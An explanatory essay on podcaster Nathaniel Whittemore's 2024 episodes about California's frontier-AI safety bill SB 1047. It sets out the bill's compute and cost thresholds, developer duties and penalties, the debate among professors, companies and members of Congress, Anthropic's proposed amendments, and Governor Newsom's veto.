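# Nathaniel Whittemore's coverage of California SB 1047 and its veto

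## The bill and Whittemore's episodes about it

Nathaniel Whittemore hosts *The AI Daily Brief*, a daily podcast of news and analysis about artificial intelligence. It covers topics from image generators to the disruption of work and the dangers of very advanced systems. The show used to be called *The AI Breakdown*, and Whittemore still used that name in his show notes in April 2024. Most episodes that year lasted between ten and twenty minutes. Many were about AI in business, and the show notes include ads for a library of AI tutorials, so the listeners are probably people who use AI at work more than specialists in regulating it. Between August and October 2024, Whittemore devoted three episodes and part of a fourth to SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill, the legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor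 Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

The bill's full name was the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, and usually one of the most expensive to train. In the bill's opening findings, the legislature was less concerned about the models of 2024 than about later ones, which might help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or mount cyberattacks. The bill changed a good deal on its way through the two houses, and the provisions below are from the version that reached Newsom. That version is available in an online archive of AI legislation as AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024).

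### Which models fell under it

The bill's duties apply to "covered models". A new model is covered if its training takes more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic) and that computing costs more than $100 million. The developer must make a reasonable estimate of the cost, using the average market price of cloud computing when training starts. People in this debate call the operations figure a compute threshold.

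The bill's two tests, 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, coincide only when 10^18 operations cost one dollar. If computing is cheaper than that, a model can pass 10^26 operations and still fall outside the bill because its computing cost less than $100 million. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency was to revise the compute threshold every year, but it could not change the dollar threshold, which would have risen only with inflation. So as computing got cheaper, a model would have needed an ever larger training run to fall under the law.

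The bill has a separate rule for fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning means training a finished model on additional data, which adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who fine-tunes a covered model becomes the developer of a new covered model if the work takes at least 3 × 10^25 operations and costs more than $10 million. This was a sensitive issue for people who build on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and alter. Wiener cited the $10 million figure as a response to their concerns, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024).

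Suppose a laboratory pays $150 million for the computing to train a model and gets 2 × 10^26 operations, at an invented price of 75 cents per 10^18 operations. Both the cost and the computing exceed the bill's thresholds, so the model is covered. A start-up then downloads the weights and spends $5 million on fine-tuning, which buys about 6.7 × 10^24 operations at the same price. That is half the money and less than a quarter of the computing that would make the start-up a developer in the bill's sense, so it has no duties under the bill.

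A budget of $15 million would buy the start-up 2 × 10^25 operations. That meets the dollar threshold but not the compute threshold, so the result would be a "covered model derivative", and the laboratory that trained the original model would have the duty to take care over it. The start-up would itself become a developer only if it spent $22.5 million, which would buy 3 × 10^25 operations.

The bill's definition of a derivative covers unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies whose fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, it excludes the $5 million version, even though removing a model's safeguards may cost far less than $10 million. The laboratory still could not ignore such copies, because its testing had to address the risks of "post-training modifications", a term that includes fine-tuning at any price. But the text does not make clear who would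 have been responsible for harm done by a cheaply fine-tuned copy, and a court would have had to decide.

### What a developer had to do

Nearly all the duties refer to "critical harm", which the bill defines as any of four kinds of harm. The first is mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it. The third is harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human supervision and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The fourth is any other grave harm of comparable severity. Harm does not count if it comes from information that an ordinary person could reasonably have found elsewhere, or if the model was one part of larger software and contributed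 nothing material to the damage.

The bill would have required the developer to take "reasonable care" to prevent these harms, a standard from negligence law that doesn't require a guarantee that nothing will go wrong. In a court case, the judge would have considered how good the developer's safety plan was, whether the company had followed it, how it compared with the plans of companies with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the company had investigated the risks. No factor would have been conclusive by itself.

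The developer must write this plan, called the "safety and security protocol", before training begins. It must describe how the company will test for critical harm, what safeguards it will use and under what conditions it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check compliance. Senior staff take responsibility for the protocol. The company reviews it every year and publishes a copy with trade secrets and security-sensitive passages redacted, and the attorney general can request the full text.

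Before training, the developer must also protect the model against theft and misuse, and build the capability for a "full shutdown". That means stopping the training run, the model and its derivatives, but only those that the developer controls. A company that has released its weights does not have to shut down copies on other people's computers. The Carnegie Endowment lists this limit to models "controlled by the developer" among the changes that reflected concerns in the open-source community.

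Before releasing the model, the company has to assess whether it could cause or materially enable critical harm, and keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summed up most of the bill's safeguards as having a policy, publishing it and then following it. That describes the paperwork fairly, but the bill also prohibits anyone from releasing a covered model, or using it beyond training and testing, if there is an "unreasonable risk" that it will cause or materially enable critical harm. This prohibition would have applied however good the company's protocol was.

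From 2026, the developer must also hire an independent auditor every year and publish the report, with redactions. A senior executive must sign an annual statement of compliance. The company must report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. These include theft of the model's weights and a model autonomously doing things no user asked for, if the event demonstrably raises the risk of critical harm.

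The bill protects employees who report to the attorney general or the labor commissioner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their company is breaking the rules or that a model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Reports about a model's risk are protected even if the model is not a covered model and the company has broken no law. Contractors and unpaid safety advisers have the same protection. Developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for complaints and give the person who complained a monthly update.

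The bill also imposes duties on companies that don't train models themselves. Operators of very large computing clusters have to identify any customer who rents enough capacity to train a covered model, and ask what the customer will use it for. This applies to clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations.

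### Penalties and public bodies

The state attorney general mainly enforces the bill, and can sue for civil penalties, damages and court orders. For the most serious violations, the penalty is at most 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For the $150 million model in the example, the maximums are $15 million and $45 million. These penalties apply where a violation causes death, injury, property damage or theft, or creates "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". The last condition allows what the debate called pre-harm enforcement, which means penalising a developer before any damage has occurred. A court can also issue an injunction before harm occurs. Developers cannot use contracts to pass the liability on to their customers, and a court can disregard a corporate structure set up to avoid paying.

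The bill creates a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which must approve the Government Operations Agency's thresholds, auditing rules and guidance before they take effect. An earlier version, described in a June 2024 California Assembly committee analysis, instead created a Frontier Model Division inside the agency. The governor appoints five board members, one each from the open-source community, the AI industry, and the fields of weapons, AI safety and infrastructure cybersecurity. Legislative leaders appoint the other four. No member may have a financial interest in a company the board regulates, which would have made the industry seat harder to fill.

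The last part of the bill, which has little to do with preventing catastrophes, would have set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster meant to widen access to computing power for AI research. The cluster would have been placed within the University of California if possible. The consortium would have had to give the legislature a plan and a cost estimate by the start of 2026. The bill provided no money for this, and the provision would have taken effect only after a state budget funded it.

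### From introduction to veto

Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024 with three coauthors. It went through ten rounds of amendments, five in each house, according to the header of the final version in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024). The Senate passed it 32 to 1 on 21 May, with seven members not voting, as LegiScan's *Votes* (2024) records. Two Assembly committees then approved it, 8 to 0 on 18 June and 9 to 1 on 2 July. The last two amendments came on 19 and 22 August.

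The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August, and the Senate approved the amended text the next day. Published totals for these two votes differ. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists 48 Assembly members voting yes. Kris Yotam's wiki's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, a weaker source because it copies the Wikipedia article, gives 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. If the Senate figure is right, the bill lost very little support there between May and August, but votes against it rose from one to nine.

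The bill reached Newsom on 9 September, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024), and he vetoed it twenty days later. One of his objections, quoted in AI Safety Newsletter's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* (2024), was that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. The legislature could have overridden the veto, but CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) lists the bill as failed, and the last entry in the bill's history is "Consideration of Governor's veto pending."

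### The episodes

Whittemore seems to have come to the bill late in this sequence. In the episode list of The AI Daily Brief, no title from 1 March to 20 April 2024 names it, although the Senate amended the bill three times in those weeks. Four episodes from August onwards deal with it:

- 9 August, 26 minutes: Whittemore (2024), in *SB1047: The World's Most Important and Problematic AI Policy Debate*, covers the arguments for and against.
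- 20 August, 17 minutes: "Nancy Pelosi Urges SB1047 Veto", on the former House Speaker's opposition.
- 31 August, 17 minutes: "US Gov't to Get Advanced Access to OpenAI, Anthropic Models", on an agreement between the two companies and the federal government, with SB 1047 as background.
- 1 October: Whittemore, in *Newsom Vetoes SB-1047, Sending Controversial AI Regulation Fight National*, reports the veto and the reactions to it.

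There may be other episodes. The 31 August title does not mention the bill either, and Whittemore could have discussed it in passing on other days that summer.

Whittemore's episodes covered the bill at different stages. On 9 August the current text was the 3 July version, which would be amended twice more before the bill was final. The Pelosi episode came out a day after the first of those amendments. By 31 August both houses had passed the bill, and Newsom had yet to decide whether to sign it.

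The written record of what Whittemore said is thin. For 9 August, 31 August and 1 October, it consists of show notes. The notes for 20 and 31 August are in the same episode list of The AI Daily Brief. All of the notes are a few sentences of advertisement. Those for the three episodes about the bill itself advertise both sides of the argument and give no verdict.

There is a fuller source for the Pelosi episode, a page of third-party notes on the site Coconote titled *Nancy Pelosi vs. California AI Bill SP 1047* (2024). The notes, which may be machine-generated, are an outline rather than a transcript, and the bill's number is wrong throughout. They are good evidence of which topics came up but much poorer evidence of Whittemore's opinions, because they seldom separate his views from those he was reporting. In one entry, for instance, the bill is "seen as" a light-touch approach, with no indication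 of who sees it that way.

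## The August 9 episode and the arguments for and against the bill

Whittemore called the first of these episodes *SB1047: The World's Most Important and Problematic AI Policy Debate*. Both adjectives describe the debate, so the title doesn't show which side he favoured. In the show notes, he contrasts advocates who see the bill as "necessary guardrails" with critics who fear it "will stifle innovation". This is a fair first summary but slightly misleading, because some of the best-known critics also wanted guardrails, but different ones, and the bill's supporters argued that safety checks would help the industry by winning public confidence.

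No written record shows whom Whittemore quoted on August 9, in what order, or what he said about them. In the Pelosi episode of The AI Daily Brief later that month, he encouraged listeners to go back to his earlier coverage. Third-party notes on that episode list the parties to the debate as professors, "Godfathers of AI", start-ups, venture capitalists and Congresswoman Zoe Lofgren. Nearly all of them had been in the news in the week of August 9, so he probably discussed them then as well. His opinion of their arguments is not on record, and the arguments have to be taken from the people who made them.

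### The news that week

On 5 August the legal publication Lawfare released a podcast interview in which Wiener defended the bill but said he was "not wedded" to the new state agency it would then have created. The next day Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist often called the "godmother of AI", attacked the bill in *Fortune*. On 7 August four professors published a letter supporting the bill, which they had given first to *TIME* (Pillay and Booth, 2024).

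The AI policy newsletter Transformer made the fight its top story on 9 August and listed more people and groups that had taken sides. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, known as a16z, had sent a 14-page letter against the bill. Lofgren had told Wiener that it "would not be good for our state". A group of University of California faculty and students also opposed it, as did Mark Farrell, a candidate for mayor of San Francisco. Among supporters, Simon Last, a co-founder of the software company Notion, compared the bill to the safety testing of cars, aircraft and prescription drugs. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, published a poll in which 65 percent of Californians supported the bill "as currently written".

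The arguments in the August 9 episode were about the 3 July version of the bill. A July summary by the law firm Orrick (2024) shows that this version already had the final two thresholds for a newly trained model, one for operations and one for cost. Other clauses changed on 19 and 22 August, mostly in the critics' favour, so an objection that fails against the 22 August version may have been stronger against the July one.

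### The case for the bill

*Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) contains most of the supporters' case. It is addressed to Newsom and the leaders of the two houses. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Lawrence Lessig teaches law at Harvard and founded Creative Commons, which promotes the free sharing of creative work. Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley.

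The letter's signatories argued that the danger is serious and that the bill requires very little in response. They wrote that people could misuse AI to attack critical infrastructure or develop weapons, and that the risk grows as companies build agents that act without human direction. They admitted that the nature and timing of these risks are uncertain, but thought some could arrive "within years, rather than decades". They offered no experiment or estimate to support this, and relied on their standing as, in their words, "some of the experts who understand these systems most".

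Bengio and colleagues called the bill "remarkably light-touch" because it has no licensing system, requires no permission before training or release, lets companies assess their own risks, and doesn't impose strict liability, which would make a developer pay for a catastrophe even if it had done nothing wrong. All of that is accurate. A company would decide for itself whether its model was safe to release, and would be liable afterwards if it had been careless. But the description leaves out two stricter provisions, the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk and the attorney general's power to go to court before any harm has happened.

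Wiener also argued that the bill only asks large laboratories to keep their promise to test their models for catastrophic risk, according to a news report copied on the site TechYes. Seven leading companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta, had indeed agreed on voluntary safeguards with President Biden in July 2023, according to the journalism magazine CJR. The professors were more careful and wrote that companies had committed to "many of" the bill's measures.

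Opponents could reply that a promise differs from a statute even where the content is the same, because a company interprets its own promise and can revise it, and no court will fine it for falling short. The professors saw this as the reason to legislate, since companies have "such massive incentives" to cut corners. They cited Boeing as an example of what happens when regulators let an industry supervise itself.

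One of their arguments is weak. They wrote that if the risks are science fiction, companies "should have no issue" with being held accountable for them. But a company that is certain its model is harmless must still write the protocol, run the tests and pay the lawyers, and it has to worry that a court will disagree about what counts as an unreasonable risk.

### Regulating models or their uses

a16z complained early on that the bill regulated the wrong thing. In June, Midha and Harris (2024), in *California's Senate Bill 1047*, introduced it to the firm's audience as a bill that "sets out to regulate AI at the model level". Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and AI investor who appears among the critics in a July article in Fortune (2024), held that the law should govern applications of AI and leave the general technology alone. The same model can write advertising copy, mark homework or help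 someone break into a power company's network. On Ng's view only the last of these is a proper target for the law.

The critics describe the bill correctly. Foley (2024), another law firm, compared it with Colorado's AI law in a summary republished by Mondaq. The Colorado law regulates AI by business sector or application, while SB 1047 covers models based on their complexity. The bill's definition of a covered model does not depend on the model's purpose.

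It is harder to say whether this is a mistake. The professors did not address the objection directly, but their examples suggest an answer. Rules on use work well for a bank or a hospital, which is easy to locate and wants to stay within the law. They do little to stop someone building a biological weapon, and if an AI agent causes the damage by itself, there may be no user to regulate. In those cases, the developer is the only party a state can realistically hold to a duty in advance.

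This answer holds only if the forecast behind it is right. CJR reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed the danger as a "science fiction scenario". If he was right, the bill would have made companies search for dangers that did not exist, and rules on use would have covered everything that mattered. But those rules would have missed the worst cases if the professors were right. Reading the bill can't settle this disagreement, and in August 2024 neither side had evidence that could have convinced the other.

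Li's version of the complaint mixes sound and unsound points. Li (2024) wrote in *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm...* that the bill ignores "bias and deepfakes". That is true, since neither fits the definition of critical harm. But this is a complaint about the legislature's priorities, and the legislature could have passed a law on deepfakes alongside this one. Li also called the threshold arbitrary and wrote as if the bill covered any model that exceeded either the computing limit or the cost limit. Under the July definition a model had to exceed both, so the bill covered fewer models than *Fortune*'s readers would have thought.

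Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which work on open software and open AI models, told Wiener that the bill's computing thresholds would become obsolete, according to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*. Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told GZERO Media that it was hard to know whether the rules would age well, "even with the flexibility in the bill".

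Supporters answer that the agency could revise the compute threshold every year. This addresses only part of the criticism, because the agency had no such power over the dollar threshold. The critics were right that, under the bill's text, a dangerous model trained for $40 million would have stayed outside the law until the legislature changed it.

### Liability for what others do

Li's first objection was that if someone misuses a model, the bill "holds liable the party responsible and the original developer of that model". She argued that developers, "particularly budding coders and entrepreneurs", cannot predict every possible use, so they would all become defensive.

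Suppose a criminal group downloads a covered model, strips out its safeguards and uses it to shut down a regional power grid, causing $600 million of damage. Under the definitions of 22 August, which LegiPlex reproduces, this is a critical harm only if the model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it that an ordinary person could not have found elsewhere. The developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model must also have caused the harm or materially enabled it. The attorney general would still have to show that the developer had failed in one of its duties. If the attack had caused $60 million of damage and no mass casualties, it would almost certainly not have counted as a critical harm.

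Li was right that a developer could be held responsible for a crime someone else commits with its model, but wrong to suggest that the developer would have to foresee every use, since the bill concerns a short list of disasters. The budding coders she mentioned would not be covered, because they do not spend $100 million on a training run.

The complaint that the standard was unclear is more convincing, especially for the text of 9 August. An early draft required developers who wanted an exemption to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of hazardous capabilities. The Senate softened this to "provide reasonable assurance", as MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* explains. That was still the standard when Whittemore's episode came out, and the more familiar "reasonable care" replaced it later that month.

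There were doubts about how much assurance a developer could give that a model was safe. In the same week, Transformer reported that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had found that evaluations alone "are not sufficient for determining the safety" of these large general-purpose models. Meta had already complained that the bill would "rely on standards that do not exist", in a letter that Fortune (2024) quoted in July. The bill would also have let the attorney general ask a court to act against a model that seemed unsafe, and CJR noted that it was unclear what would meet that test.

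Wiener replied on the *Lawfare* podcast that the bill is "not about guaranteeing that your model is not going to cause harm". The bill required a developer to make a reasonable evaluation and, if it found a real risk of catastrophe, take reasonable steps to reduce it. Courts apply similar standards to surgeons and engineers, and work out the details case by case. But courts can consult long-established professional practice in those fields, while AI safety testing had very little in 2024, so the first companies to be sued would have borne the expense of establishing what the standard meant.

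The bill's text of 22 August also leaves all rights and remedies under existing law in place. Victims of the attack on the power grid could therefore have sued the developer for negligence with or without SB 1047, though they might well have lost.

### Open-weight models, universities and start-ups

Critics made their most alarming claims about open-weight models. In an open letter that Fortune quoted in July, a16z predicted that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development" and have a "chilling effect" on investment and small businesses. Li expected the harm to come from the "kill switch". She wrote that programmers will hesitate to write code and collaborate if they fear that the models they download and build on "will be deleted", and that this would "devastate the open-source community".

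The 22 August text does not support this, since the shutdown duty covers only copies that the developer controls. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* reports that Wiener gave critics much the same reply. He also said that he had amended the bill to "accommodate the unique needs of the open-source community", according to MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes*. One such amendment limited the shutdown duty to controlled copies, so people who had read an early draft had better grounds for alarm.

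A narrower form of the objection still holds. Once a company has published a model's weights, it can't watch for misuse, repair a faulty safeguard or cut off a customer, as it could if it ran the model on its own servers, so it has to make the right decision before release. The bill also required it to test for what other people might do to the model afterwards, and the definition of such modifications expressly includes "removing safeguards". Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, said in Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?* that it is "essentially impossible" for companies that release open-source code to track the changes people make to it. He was commenting on a later, milder version of the bill, which he still expected to impose a significant burden.

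Open release would therefore have carried more legal risk than keeping a model private. Supporters could accept this as appropriate, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public. If a model could not help anyone cause mass casualties, its developer could have tested it, recorded the results and released it. How many models the public would have lost depends on how dangerous the largest ones were going to be, which LeCun and the professors disagreed about. It also depends on how cautious the companies' lawyers would have been, since they might well have advised against releasing even harmless models.

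Li also worried about universities, and wrote that the bill would deal a "death knell" to academic AI. She conceded in the same article that academic models "fall beneath this threshold" and would be covered only if universities got far more money for computing. Even then, the bill might not have covered public universities. The final text says a developer is a "person", which it defines to include individuals, companies and "any other nongovernmental organization". Read literally, that leaves out the state's own institutions but not a private university like Stanford. Academics did have reason to fear an indirect effect, because they study open-weight models that companies train and might have had fewer new ones to study.

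The same is true of most start-ups. Very few spend $100 million on training one model, and Bengio and colleagues describe such costs as "out of reach for all but the largest startups", which implies that a few would have been covered. The bill made no exception for small companies, so a young firm that crossed the threshold would have had the same duties as Google, with fewer people to carry them out. On 9 August the bill also lacked the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning, a protection for start-ups that adapt other companies' models, which was added later that month.

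The state's Chamber of Commerce warned that companies might leave California to avoid the rules, Fortune reported. The professors pointed out that moving headquarters would not have exempted a company, because the bill applied to every developer doing business in California. They thought it absurd that large companies would give up the world's fifth-largest economy over safety testing. a16z's prediction about investment can't be checked against the bill's text because it is a guess about how investors would have reacted. The professors' claim that safety checks would strengthen public confidence in AI companies is a similar guess.

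### The interests on each side

Li's article did not mention that her new company had raised $100 million from investors including a16z, which Transformer called a "significant conflict of interest". The company was already worth $1 billion, according to the newsletter The Deep View. By the end of September it had raised $230 million (Fortune, 2024), enough to pay for a training run that the bill would have covered. LeCun worked for Meta, which publishes open-weight models and lobbied against the bill, and a16z invests in AI companies.

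Transformer also noted that Google, which opposed the bill, was Lofgren's largest donor, and that her letter to Wiener first became public in a tweet by Martin Casado, a partner at a16z. The newsletter took the tweet as a possible sign that a16z had helped to write or distribute the letter. The tweet is weak evidence for that, since Lofgren's staff could have given a copy to an ally.

The bill's supporters had interests too. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, disclosed in its newsletter that its political arm co-sponsored the bill. CJR reported that the center also helped draft the bill and has ties to effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing as much good as possible with limited money. The movement's donors fund a good deal of AI safety research. In the Pelosi episode, Whittemore covered the accusation that safety groups are well funded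 and lobby heavily, though the third-party notes do not record who made it.

Two of the four professors had professional reasons to want governments to take these dangers seriously. Russell directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI, as the letter states. Bengio became scientific director of a British government project on AI safety in the same week. The bill would not have earned either of them money through these posts, whereas the companies and investors opposing it had a direct financial stake in its defeat.

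## Anthropic's position, the August amendments and Pelosi's opposition

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, sided with neither the bill's supporters nor its opponents that summer. It trained models large enough that the bill's thresholds might cover them, and it agreed with the bill's aims, but on 23 July it asked the legislature to rewrite much of the text. Hank Dempsey, who led the company's state and local policy work, sent the request to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, the last committee the bill had to pass. Anthropic (2024) promised to support SB 1047 if the legislature made every change on its list, but said it "may or may not" do so if the legislature made only some of them.

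Anthropic accepted the supporters' main premise. It wrote that AI systems at the time were "in most cases not yet capable" of catastrophic harm, that later ones probably would be soon, and that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage the danger. So it wanted to keep what it called the bill's "safety core", which was that every large developer should have a safety plan, tell the public the truth about it and have a reason to make it work.

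Anthropic's main objection was to pre-harm enforcement. The July text let the state sue for large penalties over an inadequate safety plan even if the model had hurt nobody, and Anthropic thought nobody yet knew what an adequate plan looked like. Its leaders had spent months on the company's plan, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the first product launch under it still "uncovered many ambiguities". A state agency that had never built a frontier model could easily do worse, and companies would then have to comply even where the agency was wrong.

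The company proposed deterrence instead. A developer would have to publish a plan but could decide what went into it. The state could act in advance only against a company that had no plan, ignored its plan, lied about it, or had a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If a defect in the plan materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic contrasted this with a terrorist who uses a laptop to plan an attack. Courts rightly wouldn't blame the laptop's maker, who has no way to prevent the attack. But a developer can train a model to refuse, so in Anthropic's view it has a duty to try.

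One weakness of this scheme is that damages deter a company only up to the amount it can pay. An engineered epidemic could cost far more than a firm like Anthropic was worth. A company that would go bankrupt either way has little reason to care how much worse the disaster gets. The exception for imminent risks helps only if someone notices the risk in time.

### What the committee changed

The committee passed the bill on 15 August with amendments that drew heavily on Anthropic's list. KQED reported that the vote was along party lines. The table compares the company's main requests with the amended text.

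| Anthropic's request | Result |
|---|---|
| Narrow pre-harm enforcement | Largely adopted: the main penalties require harm or an imminent threat, but the attorney general can still seek an injunction earlier |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Adopted, though the Government Operations Agency took over some of its powers |
| Make the quality of the safety plan a factor in judging "reasonable care" | Adopted |
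| Remove the language on perjury | Adopted |
| Count a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10 percent of the original cost, whichever is higher | Partly adopted: a $10 million minimum, without the 10 percent rule |
| Drop customer checks by cloud providers | Not adopted |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | Not adopted: the limit stayed at 72 hours |
| Limit whistleblower protection to employees, and to false statements about the plan or failure to follow it | Not adopted |
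| Delete the catch-all category of critical harm | Not adopted |

Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, and other opponents had used the perjury clause to argue that the bill could put developers in jail, according to *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*, a San Francisco Chronicle story republished by Government Technology. Under the old text, a developer who certified a model as reasonably safe could have faced a perjury charge if the model later went out of control.

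Russell Wald, deputy director of the Stanford institute that Li co-founded, called the amendments "more about optics than substance" in the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). He said they appeased a couple of leading companies and did little for universities and open-source developers. The criticism about optics is too harsh, because removing most penalties before harm occurs is a substantive change. His point about who benefited is stronger, since the enforcement changes answered one large developer's requests. Meta would not discuss the amendments. Its state policy manager had said the week before that SB 1047 was "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix", though Anthropic had already sent the committee seven pages of fixes.

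### Anthropic's second letter

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote to Newsom on 21 August. In the letter, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and wrote, "we believe its benefits likely outweigh its costs", followed by "However, we are not certain of this". Amodei offered advice for either outcome but did not ask Newsom to sign, so the letter was favourable without being an endorsement. In the post *Anthropic is endorsing SB 53*, Anthropic (2025) did endorse Wiener's later transparency law for frontier developers, and said it had considered the lessons of SB 1047.

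Amodei put honesty first among the bill's benefits. Some companies still had no safety plan, others were vague about theirs, and nothing prevented companies from making misleading statements about their plans or test results. He called a law that made companies adopt some plan and be truthful about it "a major improvement, with very little downside". He also expected companies to spend more on the science of reducing risk because their liability would be tied to the quality of their plans.

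Anthropic's remaining doubts were mostly about ways pre-harm enforcement might return. The Government Operations Agency's guidance on safety plans was not binding, but its rules for auditors were, and auditors had to check compliance with the whole bill, including the broad duty of reasonable care. The agency could therefore end up dictating what safety plans contained by telling auditors what to look for. Anthropic thought this unlikely but found the wording ambiguous. Companies would have had to undergo the audit without having to adopt the auditor's recommendations. The attorney general's power to seek injunctions was another possible "vector for overreach". Among the requests the legislature had turned down, Anthropic named those on customer checks, the reporting deadline and the whistleblower rules, and it thought the burden "likely to be manageable" if the state used its powers judiciously.

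Amodei's timescales are hard to reconcile with the company's dislike of early enforcement. He wrote in the letter that serious misuse might arrive in "as little as 1-3 years", and that detailed rules might make sense in perhaps two or three, once best practices were better established. The danger could therefore come before the state knew enough to write the rules. Anthropic answered that flexible duties and the threat of liability would have to suffice in the meantime, which again raises the question of what liability can do about a disaster too large for anyone to pay for.

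### Pelosi and the eight members of Congress

Whittemore's episode on Pelosi appeared on 20 August, a day before Amodei's letter, so it cannot have covered Anthropic's final position. Pelosi had called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed" and "more harmful than helpful", as quoted in TechCrunch's *Nancy Pelosi criticizes California AI bill as 'ill-informed'*. She attributed the first judgement to "many of us in Congress" and cited the concerns of Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, all from the Bay Area. Fortune (2024) cited a Politico report that Wiener was interested in Pelosi's House seat and might one day run against her daughter Christine for it. That is a possible motive for her opposition, but nothing shows that it influenced her.

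Those three colleagues and five other California Democrats, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa, had written to Newsom on 15 August, the day of the committee vote, and urged him to veto the bill if it reached him. Their letter addressed the text before the amendments. On 19 August Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote again, this time to Robert Rivas, the speaker of the Assembly. They praised "great improvements", including more public reporting, but still asked the legislature to reject the bill.

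Lofgren had already made most of the argument in a 7 August letter to Wiener, published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024). Wiener (2024) answered four days later in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth organisation that co-sponsored the bill, replied to Pelosi and the eight members after the committee vote.

Lofgren objected that the bill required firms to follow guidance from industry and from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards, and that this guidance did not yet exist. Gandhi disputed both points in *Setting the Record Straight*, saying that the bill did not make the guidance compulsory and that NIST had published some in July. Gandhi was right that the guidance was not compulsory. Even before the amendments, Anthropic had described only a duty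 to "consider" official guidance. Wiener described NIST's progress more accurately, conceding that it had issued a detailed draft but not yet the final version.

The amended bill depended less on finished standards than the members implied, since a court could compare a company's plan with those of similar companies. But the state still had to write the auditing rules, and an auditor can't easily certify "reasonable care" in a field without settled practice. Lofgren and Eshoo called AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge" and concluded that the evidence did not yet justify so restrictive a law. Anthropic agreed that the science was young, but thought this was also a reason to make companies invest in it. Wiener argued that waiting for completely clear standards would mean never legislating. He overstated the problem, since a legislature could wait for one NIST document,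 but the field changes so fast that lawmakers would soon be waiting for the next one.

Third-party notes on the AI Daily Brief episode list another point from the letter, that a compute threshold would be obsolete by the time the law was enacted. Only the legislature could have updated that threshold until the agency's yearly revisions began in 2027. The fixed dollar threshold was the more lasting problem. If the price of computing halved, the $150 million training run from the earlier example would cost $75 million and fall outside the bill, however dangerous the model was.

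So the members had found a real defect, although it is hard to reconcile with their warnings about the economy. A threshold that exempts more models each year also imposes lower costs each year, unless the leading companies' spending grows fast enough to keep their models above it. In July, Anthropic had the opposite worry and wanted the agency to be able to raise the threshold so that the law would cover fewer models.

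**Hypothetical harms.** In a letter quoted by Roll Call (2024), the members called the bill "skewed toward addressing extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks" and complained that it largely ignored misinformation and deepfakes. Wiener replied that the bill was not about existential risk. The definition of critical harm mostly supports him, because it includes cyberattacks that cause $500 million in damage, which is far less severe than human extinction. He also listed nine other AI bills then before the legislature, on matters such as deepfake pornography, deceptive election material and automated decisions. He explained that California usually considers such measures one at a time, while Congress often bundles them. His list answers the complaint about deepfakes well, but it includes nothing on environmental impacts or lost jobs, which Lofgren had also mentioned.

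They also disagreed about the evidence. Lofgren saw "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Wiener cited Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who expected models to be able to create new pathogens soon, and pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had named biological weapons as a potential threat. This was expert opinion about the near future and did not prove harm. Gandhi went further and wrote that AI systems had "already provided practical assistance with acquiring biological weapons", a much stronger claim than Anthropic's description of the systems of the day.

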